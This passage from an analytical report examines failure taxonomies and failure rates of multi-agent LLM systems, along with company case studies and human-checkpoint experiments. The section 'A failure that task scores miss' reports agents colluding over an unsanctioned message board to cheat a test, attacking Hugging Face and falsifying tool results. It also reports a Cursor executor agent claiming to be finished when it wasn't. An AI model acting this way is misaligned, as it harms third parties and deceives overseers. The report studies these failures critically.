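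The judge then labelled the remaining traces, so the shares published in March 2025 are based mostly on a model's labels, although people devised the categories. The NeurIPS conference version, also titled *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, extends the approach to more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks (ready-made software for running agents).

### Fourteen ways to fail

The resulting list, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), has 14 failure modes in three groups. The shares in the last column of the table are from the second version of the preprint, as cited in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

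| Group | Failure modes | Share, March 2025 | Share, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop | 37.2% | 41.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning | 31.4% | 36.9% |
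| Verification and termination | Stopping too early; missing or incomplete checks; incorrect checks | 31.4% | 21.3% |

An example from the first group involves ChatDev, a framework that simulates a software company staffed by agents. A user asked for a chess game that accepts standard notation such as "Qd4". ChatDev built one that expects the coordinates of the starting and finishing squares.

In the second group, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent read in the documentation that the username was the phone number, but it used the email address anyway and didn't mention the discrepancy. The supervisor never asked about it and marked the task as failed after a few more attempts.

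The third group includes another chess program written by ChatDev, where the verifier only checked that the code compiled. It never ran the program or compared it with the rules of chess, so it approved a game that accepted malformed moves.

In the March data, the most common failure modes were disobeying the task specification (15.2 percent of labels), incorrect checks (13.6 percent) and repeating steps (11.5 percent). A trace can have several labels. The published percentages are all consistent with a total of 382 labels on 151 traces, or about 2.5 per trace. If each mode counts at most once per trace, disobeying the task specification occurred in 58 traces, or 38 percent.

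The groups also tend to occur together, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.52. In the login job, the specification might omit the lockout rule, the server agent might not ask about it, and the tester might try only correct passwords. The failed run would then have a label in every group, and the labels wouldn't show which mistake mattered most.

MAST also doesn't cover every kind of team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the traces came from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Three modes (repeating steps, losing the history and restarting the conversation) depend on that sharing and don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. MAST has no category for problems specific to separate agents, such as a capability that the rest of the team never discovers.

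### Why the mix is not a rate

Suppose team A fails 10 runs out of 100, and eight of those failures are missed checks. Team B fails 60 runs out of 100, and 15 of those are missed checks. Missed checks make up 80 percent of A's failures and only 25 percent of B's, but B misses a check almost twice as often. A reader who saw only the two percentages would conclude that A has the worse checks, and could not tell that B fails six times as often.

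The March data has a real case of this. ChatDev had fewer verification failures than failures of the other two kinds. In AG2, a toolkit for building conversations between agents, verification failures outnumbered misalignment between agents. Yet ChatDev failed 75 percent of its tasks and AG2 failed 15 percent. The tasks were very different, so these rates don't show that AG2 is the better framework, but they do show that a system with a small share of verification failures can still be unreliable.

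The same caution applies to changes over time. The share of verification failures fell by ten points between the first two versions, but the second drew on more traces and frameworks, so the drop doesn't mean the checks improved. The share also has to fall when the other groups' combined share rises. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* still cited the second version in June 2026, after the preprint's final revision. *Maat* (2026), which proposes fixed rules for checking handoffs, leaves out the frequencies of individual modes because the percentages in the preprint's latest revision differ from those in its earlier drafts.

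### Failure rates by framework

The actual failure rates appear in a separate chart, which also changed between versions. The rates all come from runs with GPT-4o and Claude-3, models from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how the same frameworks would perform with a current model.

| Framework | Organisation | Benchmark | Failed, March 2025 | Failed, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 | Conversation between agents | GSM-Plus, then OlympiadBench | 15.2% | 41.0% |
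| MetaGPT | Software roles in sequence | ProgramDev | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| Magentic-One | Coordinator with workers | GAIA | not included | 62.0% |
| ChatDev | Software company, phase by phase | ProgramDev | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| HyperAgent | Planner with three specialists | SWE-Bench Lite | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| AppWorld | Supervisor with an agent per app | AppWorld, Test-C | 86.7% | 86.7% |

The benchmarks cover mathematics problems (AG2), small programs (ProgramDev), bugs in real software (SWE-Bench Lite), questions for a general assistant (GAIA) and errands across everyday apps (AppWorld). Because of these differences, the rates aren't directly comparable, according to the revised chart's caption. Small task sets also add sampling error. The three frameworks with a coordinator have three of the four highest failure rates, but they also had some of the hardest tasks. None of the six frameworks is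 clearly a swarm.

AG2's failure rate rose because the benchmark changed. GSM-Plus contains school arithmetic problems with small alterations meant to trip up a model, while OlympiadBench uses competition problems. The 15.2 percent also seems to come from a different model than the chart's caption suggests. With the older GPT-4, AG2 averaged 84.75 percent correct over six repetitions of 200 exercises, which matches that figure. With GPT-4o, AG2 got 84.25 percent right, which would have appeared as 15.8 percent failed. Because the two AG2 figures differ in benchmark and quite possibly in model, the jump from 15 to 41 percent is not evidence that AG2 got worse.

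MetaGPT's change is harder to explain because the benchmark kept its name. In March 2025, ProgramDev had 32 tasks, and ChatDev's 75 percent failure rate meant it failed 24. The revised rates can't come from one run of each of those tasks, because a third of 32 isn't a whole number. They would fit a set of 30 tasks, with 18 failures for MetaGPT and 20 for ChatDev. But dropping two tasks can't raise MetaGPT's failures from about 11 to 18, and stricter scoring alone can't explain why ChatDev's rate fell. The researchers must have run the systems again, replaced many of the tasks, or changed the scoring in a way that raised MetaGPT's rate and lowered ChatDev's. The published rates aren't enough to tell which.

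Whatever the cause, MetaGPT's lead over ChatDev shrank from 41 points in March to less than seven in the revision. Anyone who had chosen MetaGPT for its 34 percent would then have had very little reason to prefer it.

### Two repairs to ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix some of the failures they had found. In ChatDev, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before they had covered all the user's requirements. The researchers changed the instructions so that only the more senior agent, in this case the chief executive, could end a conversation. In the revised paper, they report a gain of 9.4 percent from this change and 15.6 percent from a second one, which added a check of the program against the high-level goal.

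Both gains are percentage points of success on ProgramDev, and they match the results published in March.

| ChatDev version | ProgramDev tasks solved, of 32 | Success | Success on HumanEval (short functions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| New instructions, senior agent decides | 11 | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| Work loops back until approved | 13 | 40.6% | 91.5% |

(The task counts follow from the percentages. The March introduction gives the improvement as 14 percent, which matches neither repair.)

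The gains of three and five tasks are encouraging, but either could be partly luck, and the better version still failed 19 of 32 tasks. The first repair also changed more than the CEO's authority. Under the new instructions, as described in March, the verifiers had to look for edge cases specific to the task, which may have helped as much as the rule about who ends a discussion.

The second repair is closer to a gate. The original ChatDev went through its phases once. In the March account, the new version stopped only when the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied every review, or when it reached a maximum number of rounds. A verifier that only compiles the code has a *d* near zero for any error that still compiles, such as a chess game with the wrong rules. Comparing the program with the user's goal should raise *d*.

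That reading is sensible, but the loop also gave the agents more attempts and more computing. A fairer test would let the original ChatDev revise its program the same number of times without an approving agent. The experiment also doesn't show how often the approving agent rejected good work, which made the results much worse in the arithmetic.

A similar experiment with AG2 used more tasks and six repetitions, and its results were less favourable to separate checkers. The original team was a student agent and an assistant that could run code. In one version, the researchers gave the pair clearer instructions with a section on verification. In another, they replaced the pair with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation.

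| Failure rate on 200 GSM-Plus exercises | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 15.3% | 15.8% |
| Same pair, told to verify | 10.3% | 11.0% |
| New team with a verifier | 14.5% | 11.2% |

With GPT-4, the new team's small improvement could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.4). With GPT-4o, both versions helped (*p* = 0.03), but adding the verifier still did no better than giving the existing agents an instruction. An agent may be able to check its own school arithmetic well enough. The problem solver in the new team also had no tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the verifier's effect.

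Cemri and colleagues argue that not every failure is the verifier's fault, even though a perfect verifier would catch them all, because poor specifications, design and communication also contribute. If the agents couldn't repair a customer's login page, a perfect verifier would halt the run without helping the customer.

### Whether each design has its own failures

In October 2026, *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* used the MAST labels to ask whether a team's design predicts how it will fail. Its main data is a selection of 851 traces from the MAST release. The researchers counted how often each of the 14 modes occurred under each design and compared the counts with what they would expect if every design had the same mix. The usual summary of such differences is

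χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*,

where *O* is the observed count in a cell of the table and *E* the expected one. They obtained 409.9, with a *p*-value of about 10⁻⁷⁰.

So the mixes of failures almost certainly differ between designs. The evidence is weaker than the *p*-value suggests, because the test treats every label as a separate observation, although several can come from one trace. The test also doesn't explain why the mixes differ. A failure described below as "typical" of a design occurred more often than expected under that design, but it may not be the design's most common failure.

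| Design | Natural traces | Framework they came from | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered (a one-way pipeline) | 256 | ChatDev | Withheld or ignored information |
| Centralized | 165 | Magentic-One | Stopping too early, missing or incorrect checks |
| Shared message pool | 430 | MetaGPT | Drift from the original meaning of the task |
| Decentralized | 0 | none | Agents violating their roles |

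The researchers offer a plausible mechanism for each. In a centralized team, the coordinator's idea of a finished job gradually diverges from what the workers are doing. A shared pool fills with messages whose scope is unclear, and later readers reinterpret them.

In one MetaGPT trace that illustrates the problem with pools, the task was to build a command-line tool for transferring files. A reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester could read this request in the pool, but wrote tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers. Those tests passed the next review. Each exchange made sense on its own, but the tool still would not have handled interrupted transfers.

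Some of the paper's failure names for two of the designs don't match their MAST codes, however. The paper lists the pool's typical failures as specification violations (2.2), inconsistency (2.3) and a mismatch between reasoning and action (2.6). In MAST, 2.2 is failing to ask for clarification and 2.3 is drifting off the task. The paper also uses 2.1 for role violations, but in MAST 2.1 is restarting the conversation. If the codes are right and the names wrong, one of the pool's typical failures is that agents don't ask for clarification, which calls for a different remedy than agents violating the specification.

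The 851 traces contain no decentralized team, and the reported *p*-value fits a comparison of three designs, although the paper gives the degrees of freedom for four. The decentralized row's finding about role violations comes from two other collections, in which the researchers mostly planted the faults themselves. In the larger one, each planted fault had a fixed MAST code and the researchers kept only runs that scored badly on the targeted behaviour, so the mix of failures depends heavily on what they chose to plant.

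### Design, framework and task

The bigger difficulty is that each design in the 851 traces is represented by a single framework, so "centralized" means Magentic-One and "layered" means ChatDev. Each framework also has its own instructions, roles and stopping rules. If Magentic-One's agents often stop too early, the cause may be the coordinator or a badly worded instruction about when to finish. Tasks probably differ between designs too, since in the runs behind the MAST failure rates, MetaGPT and ChatDev write software while Magentic-One answers general questions. The chi-squared test cannot separate the effect of a design from the effect of its framework.

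The paper's results suggest that the framework matters a great deal. The researchers trained a conventional classifier to predict failure modes from features of the traces. They scored it with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalizes both missed failures and false alarms, and weights rare and common modes equally. The classifier scored 0.490 when the training and test traces came from the same frameworks, but 0.226 on a framework absent from the training data. For that framework, it mostly predicted the two modes most common in the others. The new framework also had a new design, so the drop can't separate the effect of the framework from that of the design.

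The same problem affects the paper's practical result, that an LLM judge diagnoses failures better when given the team's design. A small model, gpt-mini, scored 0.173 with the trace alone and 0.350 when also given the design, its typical failures, and how often each failure mode had occurred under it in 400 earlier traces. If those traces paired designs with frameworks in the same way, the frequencies would have described what usually goes wrong in MetaGPT or ChatDev. On the larger collection of planted faults, which used other systems, the same help raised gpt-mini's score only from 0.304 to 0.321. The stronger gpt-5.4 gained a little on both, from 0.372 to 0.399 on the recorded runs and from 0.320 to 0.356 on the planted faults, so information about the design may still help somewhat.

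Even the stronger model's scores against the existing labels are low. When gpt-5.4 used an adapted version of MAST's original judging instructions, its macro-F1 was 0.363. Some modes have fewer than 20 examples, so a few errors on them can lower macro-F1 sharply, but it is also unclear how many of the original labels are correct.

The smaller additional collection comes closest to isolating the effect of the design. Its 408 runs all use LangGraph, with 102 runs for each of the four designs, and the designs differ only in how the agents are connected and how they take turns. The researchers report that the typical failures remained "qualitatively consistent". But they split the runs almost evenly among seven kinds of planted fault and one condition without any, so roughly 51 runs, or about 13 per design, had no planted fault.

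## What companies and laboratories report from their own systems

Several companies have described how their own agent teams worked and failed, often on jobs much larger than a benchmark task. These accounts are good evidence that a design can do a certain job, and they include useful detail about its failures. Readers can't estimate a failure rate from them, because the authors choose which runs to describe and rarely say how many others they started. Most of the authors also work for companies that sell the agents or the models.

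### Two swarms with locks

Cursor sells a code editor with built-in agents. In January 2026, its engineer Wilson Lin described a swarm of equal agents in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. The agents coordinated through one shared file, where each agent looked up what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. An agent had to lock the file before changing it so that two agents couldn't claim the same task.

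Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock on a shared file. Some held the lock too long or never released it, and others changed the file without it. Lin's team then removed the locks and rejected a change only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took on the hard problems. The figure of two or three measures speed, not how much of the finished work was wrong.

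A few weeks later, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported a similar swarm that worked. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler without a coordinator or messages to one another. They shared only a code repository, which made them a stigmergic swarm. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions of Claude Opus 4.6 over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor and has a 99 percent pass rate on most compiler test suites. Because that rate describes one finished compiler, it can't be used to estimate how often such swarms fail.

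All of Cursor's agents needed the same lock, so they waited in a single queue. Carlini's agents each created a lock file for the task they were taking, so two agents conflicted only if they tried to take the same one. His agents also had hundreds of failing tests to choose from as tasks, and they ran on a newer model. Neither team tried the other's arrangement, so any of these differences could explain why Cursor's swarm stalled and Carlini's didn't.

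The compiler's quality depended on the model. Carlini had given the same project to earlier models, and Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

Even with Opus 4.6, the swarm got stuck when it reached the Linux kernel. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed to work, the problem was in the files that the agents' compiler had handled, so each agent could look for a different bug in different files. The same agents made progress once Carlini divided the job, which supports the earlier explanation that teams do well on divisible tasks. However, this is only one project,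 and Carlini was changing other things as he went.

Near the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini responded with a gate, a set of automatic tests meant to stop any change that broke working code. He tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations but only partly succeeded. The compiler still relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all its optimisation turned off.

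Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes an outside review by the compiler engineer Chris Lattner, who compared the compiler to "a competent textbook implementation" that a strong undergraduate team might write.

Carlini describes the agents as working without active human intervention, and nobody approved their changes. But he watched for recurring mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them, and he says most of his effort went into such tests and feedback. His account is therefore weak evidence about what a swarm would do if left unattended.

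### The hierarchies that replaced Cursor's swarm

Cursor went through several hierarchies before settling on one. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, published in February 2026, describes what went wrong with each.

In the first design, a planner wrote a plan, an executor gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to start another round. This solved many of the swarm's problems, but each round had to wait for the slowest worker, and nobody could change the plan midway. The team then merged the planner into the executor and removed the judge. The new executor sometimes slept for no reason, did the workers' jobs itself, or reported that it had finished when it hadn't. Lin thinks it had too many roles. McEntire explained his own coordinator's refusal to delegate as a rational choice, but having too many roles might explain it too.

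In the final version, a root planner hands parts of the project to subplanners, which can divide them again, and writes no code itself. Each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code, then sends the planner that requested the task a note that includes any concerns and any departures from the assignment. In the login job, a page worker could mention in this note that it had no message for a locked account, but only if its context included the fact that accounts could lock.

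This system spent about a week building a web browser, saving up to 1,000 changes per hour. Lin says that it needed no intervention once it had started and that the code ran to more than a million lines. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*. The run cannot be judged a success or a failure, because Cursor never stated what a finished browser had to do, and lines of code and saved changes measure only activity.

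Lin's team also removed two gates. The first was an "integrator", an agent that had to approve all finished work. It became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers, who could resolve conflicts themselves. The second was a rule that the code had to be completely correct before every saved change. Under that rule, a single typo could stop the whole system, and many agents would rush to fix it and interfere with one another's work. Lin says the error rate stayed "small and constant" after the team dropped the rule, but he gives no number. He suggests a clean-up pass before release instead.

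The earlier formula for gates leaves out queueing, so a gate that never made a mistake would look ideal even if hundreds of agents had to wait for it. Carlini, by contrast, made his gate stricter towards the end. He had 16 agents rather than hundreds, and a working compiler that they could break.

The version that Cursor sells has a human checkpoint in which the agent proposes a plan and waits for approval. According to Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026), this is because a slightly wrong assumption at the start can ruin a long run. Cursor says these agents produced much larger sets of changes than its other agents, and that people merged those changes at a "comparable" rate. A merge rate is closer to a success rate than a line count is, but it can't isolate the effect of the approval step, because these agents also check one another's work and follow different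 instructions.

### The same database, built by two hierarchies

In Cursor's most careful comparison, published in July 2026 as *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin had the browser system and its successor each write a new version of SQLite, a widely used database program. Lin calls both systems swarms, but this report classes them as hierarchies because their planners delegate to workers. The agents received the 835-page manual and had no access to the original code, its tests or the internet. The score was the share of queries the new database answered correctly in a test suite the agents didn't know existed.

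The old system did worst with the model Grok 4.5. Many of its problems were merge conflicts, which happen when two agents change the same part of a file in incompatible ways.

| Runs with Grok 4.5 | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | Under two hours, when the team paused it | Four hours |
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
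| Packages the code was divided into | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

Across four combinations of models, the new system scored between 73 and 85 percent after four hours, and the old one between 11 and 77 percent. No run of either system passed the whole suite in that time, but all four runs of the new system did when given longer. The new system's failure rate is therefore 100 percent with a four-hour limit and zero without one.

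Systems with the same perfect score can also differ greatly in quality. With one combination of models, the old and new systems both eventually passed every test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code for the database engine and the new one used 9,908, a difference that would matter to anyone maintaining the program.

Lin changed many things between the two systems. The new one has an impartial agent that settles merge conflicts, shared documents that record design decisions, a guide that the agents write for their successors, and reviewers that see different parts of the work. He suspects that the reviewers contributed a lot to the quality, but he reports no run without them. There is no single-agent baseline either, so the experiment shows that one hierarchy can be much better than another, but not whether the job needed a hierarchy.

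The published results also leave out a failure. Lin had wanted to include the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but it went into "runaway spirals" and there was no time to adjust the instructions for it, so he used GPT-5.5. That is a fair decision when the aim is to compare two systems on equal terms, but a failure rate calculated from the published runs would omit the spirals and show the new system succeeding four times out of four.

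The new runs cost between $1,339 and $10,565, and the cheapest used an expensive model for planning and Composer 2.5 for the rest of the work. The web note *Cursor Agent Swarms* points out that Composer is Cursor's own model. Cursor therefore also had an interest in the finding about cost.

### A research team that used more tokens

The best-known figure in favour of hierarchies comes from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead agent splits a question among subagents that search the web in parallel, then combines their findings. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent on an internal test. Both models are now more than a year old, and Anthropic published the figure while introducing the feature to customers.

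Anthropic gives neither system's score. If the 90.2 percent is a relative gain in a score that can't exceed 100, the single agent scored at most 52.6, because 52.6 × 1.902 is about 100. The single agent might have scored 10 and the multi-agent system 19, or they might have scored 50 and 95. If the score is the share of questions answered correctly, the multi-agent system would have failed 81 percent of the time in the first case and 5 percent in the second. It is uncertain whether the score is that share, because Anthropic's LLM judge gave each answer both a rubric score and a pass or fail.

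The team also used far more computing. Anthropic reports that agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. A team therefore uses almost four times as many as a single agent. In later guidance, Anthropic puts the ratio at three to ten for equivalent tasks. It says that teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens". On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. It would have been fairer to compare the team with a single agent that had four times the token budget, or four attempts and a good way to choose between them.

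Extra tokens may not be the whole explanation. One question asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 stock index. The team divided up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent searched for them one at a time and failed. This task splits very easily into separate parts, much like the financial questions in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic warns that most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can work on separately.

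In early versions of Anthropic's system, the lead agent gave short assignments such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. In response, Anthropic had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and clear boundaries. In other early runs, the system started 50 subagents for a simple question or kept searching for sources that didn't exist.

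Human testers caught a problem that the automatic tests had missed: the agents preferred web pages written to rank well in search engines over more reliable sources, such as academic papers. Anthropic then added advice on choosing sources to the agents' instructions. This change was meant to improve every later run, whereas a checkpoint that only corrects the current answer would leave later runs unchanged.

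### One agent that writes

In the same week of June 2025, Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, advised against building multi-agent systems. Walden Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, asks readers to imagine two subagents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One misunderstands its assignment and draws a background in the style of Super Mario, and the other makes a bird that doesn't match. Giving both agents the full request prevents the misunderstanding, but they may still choose different visual styles because the request doesn't specify one. This is harder to fix than the missing lockout rule, which a coordinator could supply by forwarding what the customer wrote. Yan argues from this imagined example and gives no counts of actual failures.

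By April 2026 Yan had partly changed his mind. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that some teams of agents now work in practice, provided that one agent does the writing and the others advise. In Cognition's main example, a second agent reviews the code that Devin writes. It finds an average of two bugs per set of changes, about 58 percent of them severe, such as logic errors or security holes.

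These numbers include only the bugs the reviewer found, and calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many it missed. If the reviewer catches 80 percent of bugs, an average set of changes started with 2.5 bugs and still has 0.5 after review. If it catches 40 percent, the average set started with five and still has three. Yan also doesn't report how often the reviewer objects to good code. Devin decides which objections to act on, so a false alarm may waste only a little time, but Devin could also dismiss a real bug.

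Yan found that the reviewer did best when it had seen none of Devin's earlier work. He credits the shorter context and the need to work out what the code does from the code alone. This fits Anchan and Sen's suspicion that a checker with a fresh context shares fewer of the worker's errors. But a reviewer that hasn't seen the customer's request has no reason to look for a lockout rule, so it is better suited to finding mistakes in the code than omissions.

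According to Anthropic, the most significant failure of checking agents is early victory, in which they run one or two tests, see them pass, and approve the work. Anthropic recommends explicitly telling them to run the whole test suite.

Cognition also reports poor results from having a small, fast model write the code and consult a stronger model when it had difficulty. The small model was bad at choosing when to consult the stronger one and what to ask, although the same arrangement helped when both models were strong. A checkpoint at which an agent stops to question a person depends on the same ability. One possible remedy Yan suggests is to make the small model consult the stronger one at least once, which would replace an optional checkpoint with a compulsory one.

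The single-writer rule is less strict than it sounds, because Devin can also act as a manager that splits a large task among child Devins. Yan doesn't explain how their changes stay consistent if several of them write code at once. He reports that managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, and acted as if the child agents had the same context they did. He dismisses networks of agents that negotiate freely as "mostly a distraction". Cognition sells a manager with child agents rather than such a network, which may bias his view, but Cursor's experience is also consistent with it.

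### From showcases to ordinary projects

Carlini's 16 agents and Cursor's hundreds all wrote code at the same time, which seems to contradict Yan's advice. Yan responds that these projects, unlike most real software, had a simple, verifiable test of success.

The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) makes a similar point in its Technology Radar, a regular set of ratings for software tools and methods. In April it rated swarms of coding agents "Caution" because they are costly and far from mature. It notes that the browser and the compiler both had detailed specifications, and that the compiler also had thorough test suites. Cursor's later database project had an 835-page manual. The customer who wants a login page has only a few sentences, and if she forgets to mention the lockout rule, no existing test will catch the omission.

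Thoughtworks uses "swarm" for any team of dozens or hundreds of agents whose size and membership an AI decides, and the patterns it describes include orchestrators and supervisors. Its warning therefore applies to large hierarchies at least as much as to swarms of peers. Like the practitioners quoted by CIO, Thoughtworks gives its judgement but no failure counts.

Such warnings often include a forecast from the research firm Gartner (2025), which predicted that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of "agentic AI" projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. SoftwareSeni's headline about 40 percent of multi-agent projects failing looks like a version of this forecast, with "agentic AI" changed to "multi-agent" and cancellation changed to failure. These changes matter because agentic AI also includes single-agent systems, and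 a company can cancel a project even if the system works.

The first is "multi-agent", because Gartner's forecast covers agentic projects in general, including those with a single agent. Some of the products may hardly be agents. According to Reuters' *Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be scrapped by 2027* (2025), Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agentic AI really did so, while many others had renamed an existing chatbot or assistant.

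The second is "fail", because companies also cancel projects that work. Gartner described most of the projects as early experiments, and an experiment may have served its purpose if it showed the company that the idea isn't worth the cost. The forecast also doesn't compare the designs, and its deadline is more than a year away.

### A failure that task scores miss

In all the accounts so far, teams are judged by the work they delivered. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data online. Their test scores would not have shown this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents did. The three investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent a total of six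 days at OpenAI.

About 1,200 agents were working in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary published the next day, reports that they used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face that grew out of this cheating.

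These agents were each meant to work alone, like Kim and colleagues' independent agents, but the message board turned them into a swarm. A system's diagram is therefore not enough to establish its topology. Any place where one agent can write and another can read may become a channel between them, so someone has to look for such places and monitor them. Counting agents is also a poor measure of redundancy, because 1,200 agents that share their answers don't provide 1,200 independent attempts.

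Within hours, the agents had found a general way to get the test's answers without solving its tasks. Greenblatt says they were mistaken in thinking the automatic scorer might fail them for obvious cheating. A run that cheated this way could therefore count as a success, making it a silent failure.

A person reviewing each agent's finished work might have missed the problem too, because the cooperation shows up only when someone compares many runs. More than 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts also contained tool results that an agent had deliberately falsified, although the fakes the investigators saw were easy to spot. A checkpoint that relies on transcripts therefore needs a copy that the agents can't alter.

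The figure of 700 out of 1,200 describes a single incident, in which one unreleased model produced most of the activity, so it is not a failure rate for swarms. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI supplied the transcripts and agreed on the scope with them. The scope excluded how well the safeguards had worked, so the findings don't show which checkpoint, if any, would have stopped the attack.

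## Experiments that add a human checkpoint

Running the same agents with and without a person is the most direct way to measure what a human checkpoint changes. Success usually rises when a person is involved, and in one hierarchical system it rose from 30 to 52 percent. But in most of these experiments the person knew something the agents didn't, did part of the work, or gave the agents a second attempt. One trial used 248 people who knew little more about the tasks than the agent did. Some of them could review the agent's plans, its actions or both, but this made no clear difference to average success.

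A person can raise the success rate in three ways. In the login job, the customer may mention the lockout rule, which nobody had told the agents. If the agents already knew the rule, she may notice that they left out the message for a locked account. Or she may say only that the page isn't good enough, and the next version works because the agents had another try. The same gains could also come without a checkpoint, from a fuller request in the first case, an automatic test in the second and a second run in the third. A study that reports only the total gain therefore can't show that a person was needed.

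### A hierarchy with a simulated user

Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research prototype adapted from Magentic-One, the hierarchical system in Cemri and colleagues' data. An orchestrator writes a plan and directs agents that browse the web, write code and read files. A person can edit the plan and must accept it before work starts. During the run, the person can interrupt the agents or answer their questions. The software also asks for approval before actions that its developers marked as irreversible, and a language model decides which borderline actions need approval.

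Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested Magentic-UI on 162 GAIA questions, with agents running on GPT-4o. A language model without tools played the user. In one version, this simulated user was OpenAI's o4-mini, a newer model that is stronger than GPT-4o on many tasks. In the other, it was GPT-4o with a human-written plan for solving each question.

| Simulated user | Success | Failure rate | Tasks in which the agents asked for help |
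|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 69.7% | – |
| Stronger model, no extra information | 42.6% | 57.4% | 4.3% |
| Same model, with a human-written plan | 51.9% | 48.1% | 10% |

Mozannar and colleagues describe the largest gain as 71 percent, which is relative to the 30.3. It amounts to about 22 percentage points.

The human-written plans often contained the correct answer. The researchers told the simulated user to give hints without revealing it, and this mostly worked. But in 18 percent of tasks, the agents produced no answer and the simulated user answered for them. That share is nearly as large as the whole gain. If most of those answers were right, the improvement came largely from a simulated user with access to the solution answering questions the agents had not. The simulated user also gave feedback on the plans, so the low number of requests for help understates its involvement.

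The user with the stronger model had no special information, so the 12-point gain it produced seems to be better evidence. But giving the whole team the stronger model might have worked just as well as giving it a better reviewer. Magentic-UI running entirely on o4-mini, with no user, answered 42.5 percent of GAIA's separate test questions, though the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty.

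Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real user can step in at any time. But a real user rarely has a written solution and may not pay attention. They also watched 12 people use the system on three tasks at once, but didn't measure success rates. One participant noticed that it had returned five of six recipes and decided that was good enough. Another saw that it wasn't taking ticket prices from the aquarium's own website and trusted the result anyway. Better detection wouldn't have helped in either case, because both participants had already spotted the problem, and a reviewer also has to think an error is worth correcting.

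### Expert feedback and a second attempt

Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, tested a human checkpoint at the end of the work. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave single agents 322 simple jobs that clients had paid people to do. Experienced freelancers checked each result against a list of 5 to 20 requirements and explained what was wrong, and the agent could then try again. A job counted as complete only if it met every requirement marked critical or important.

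| Model | Complete on first attempt | Complete after feedback and a retry | Share of retried jobs rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no second attempts without feedback, so they can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of a second attempt. The second attempt alone could explain much of the gain. GPT-5 completed 19.0 percent of its failed jobs when it retried with expert feedback. If every job had the same probability of success on every attempt, it would have completed 19.6 percent without feedback. Failed jobs are harder than average, so the rate without feedback would probably be lower than that and the feedback probably helped, but the size of its effect can't be determined from these data.

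Software can rescue a similar share of failures on other tasks. *DoVer* (2025) describes a tool that automatically intervenes in failed multi-agent runs. Its interventions succeeded in 17.6 percent of trials on one set of tasks and 27.5 percent on the easiest GAIA questions.

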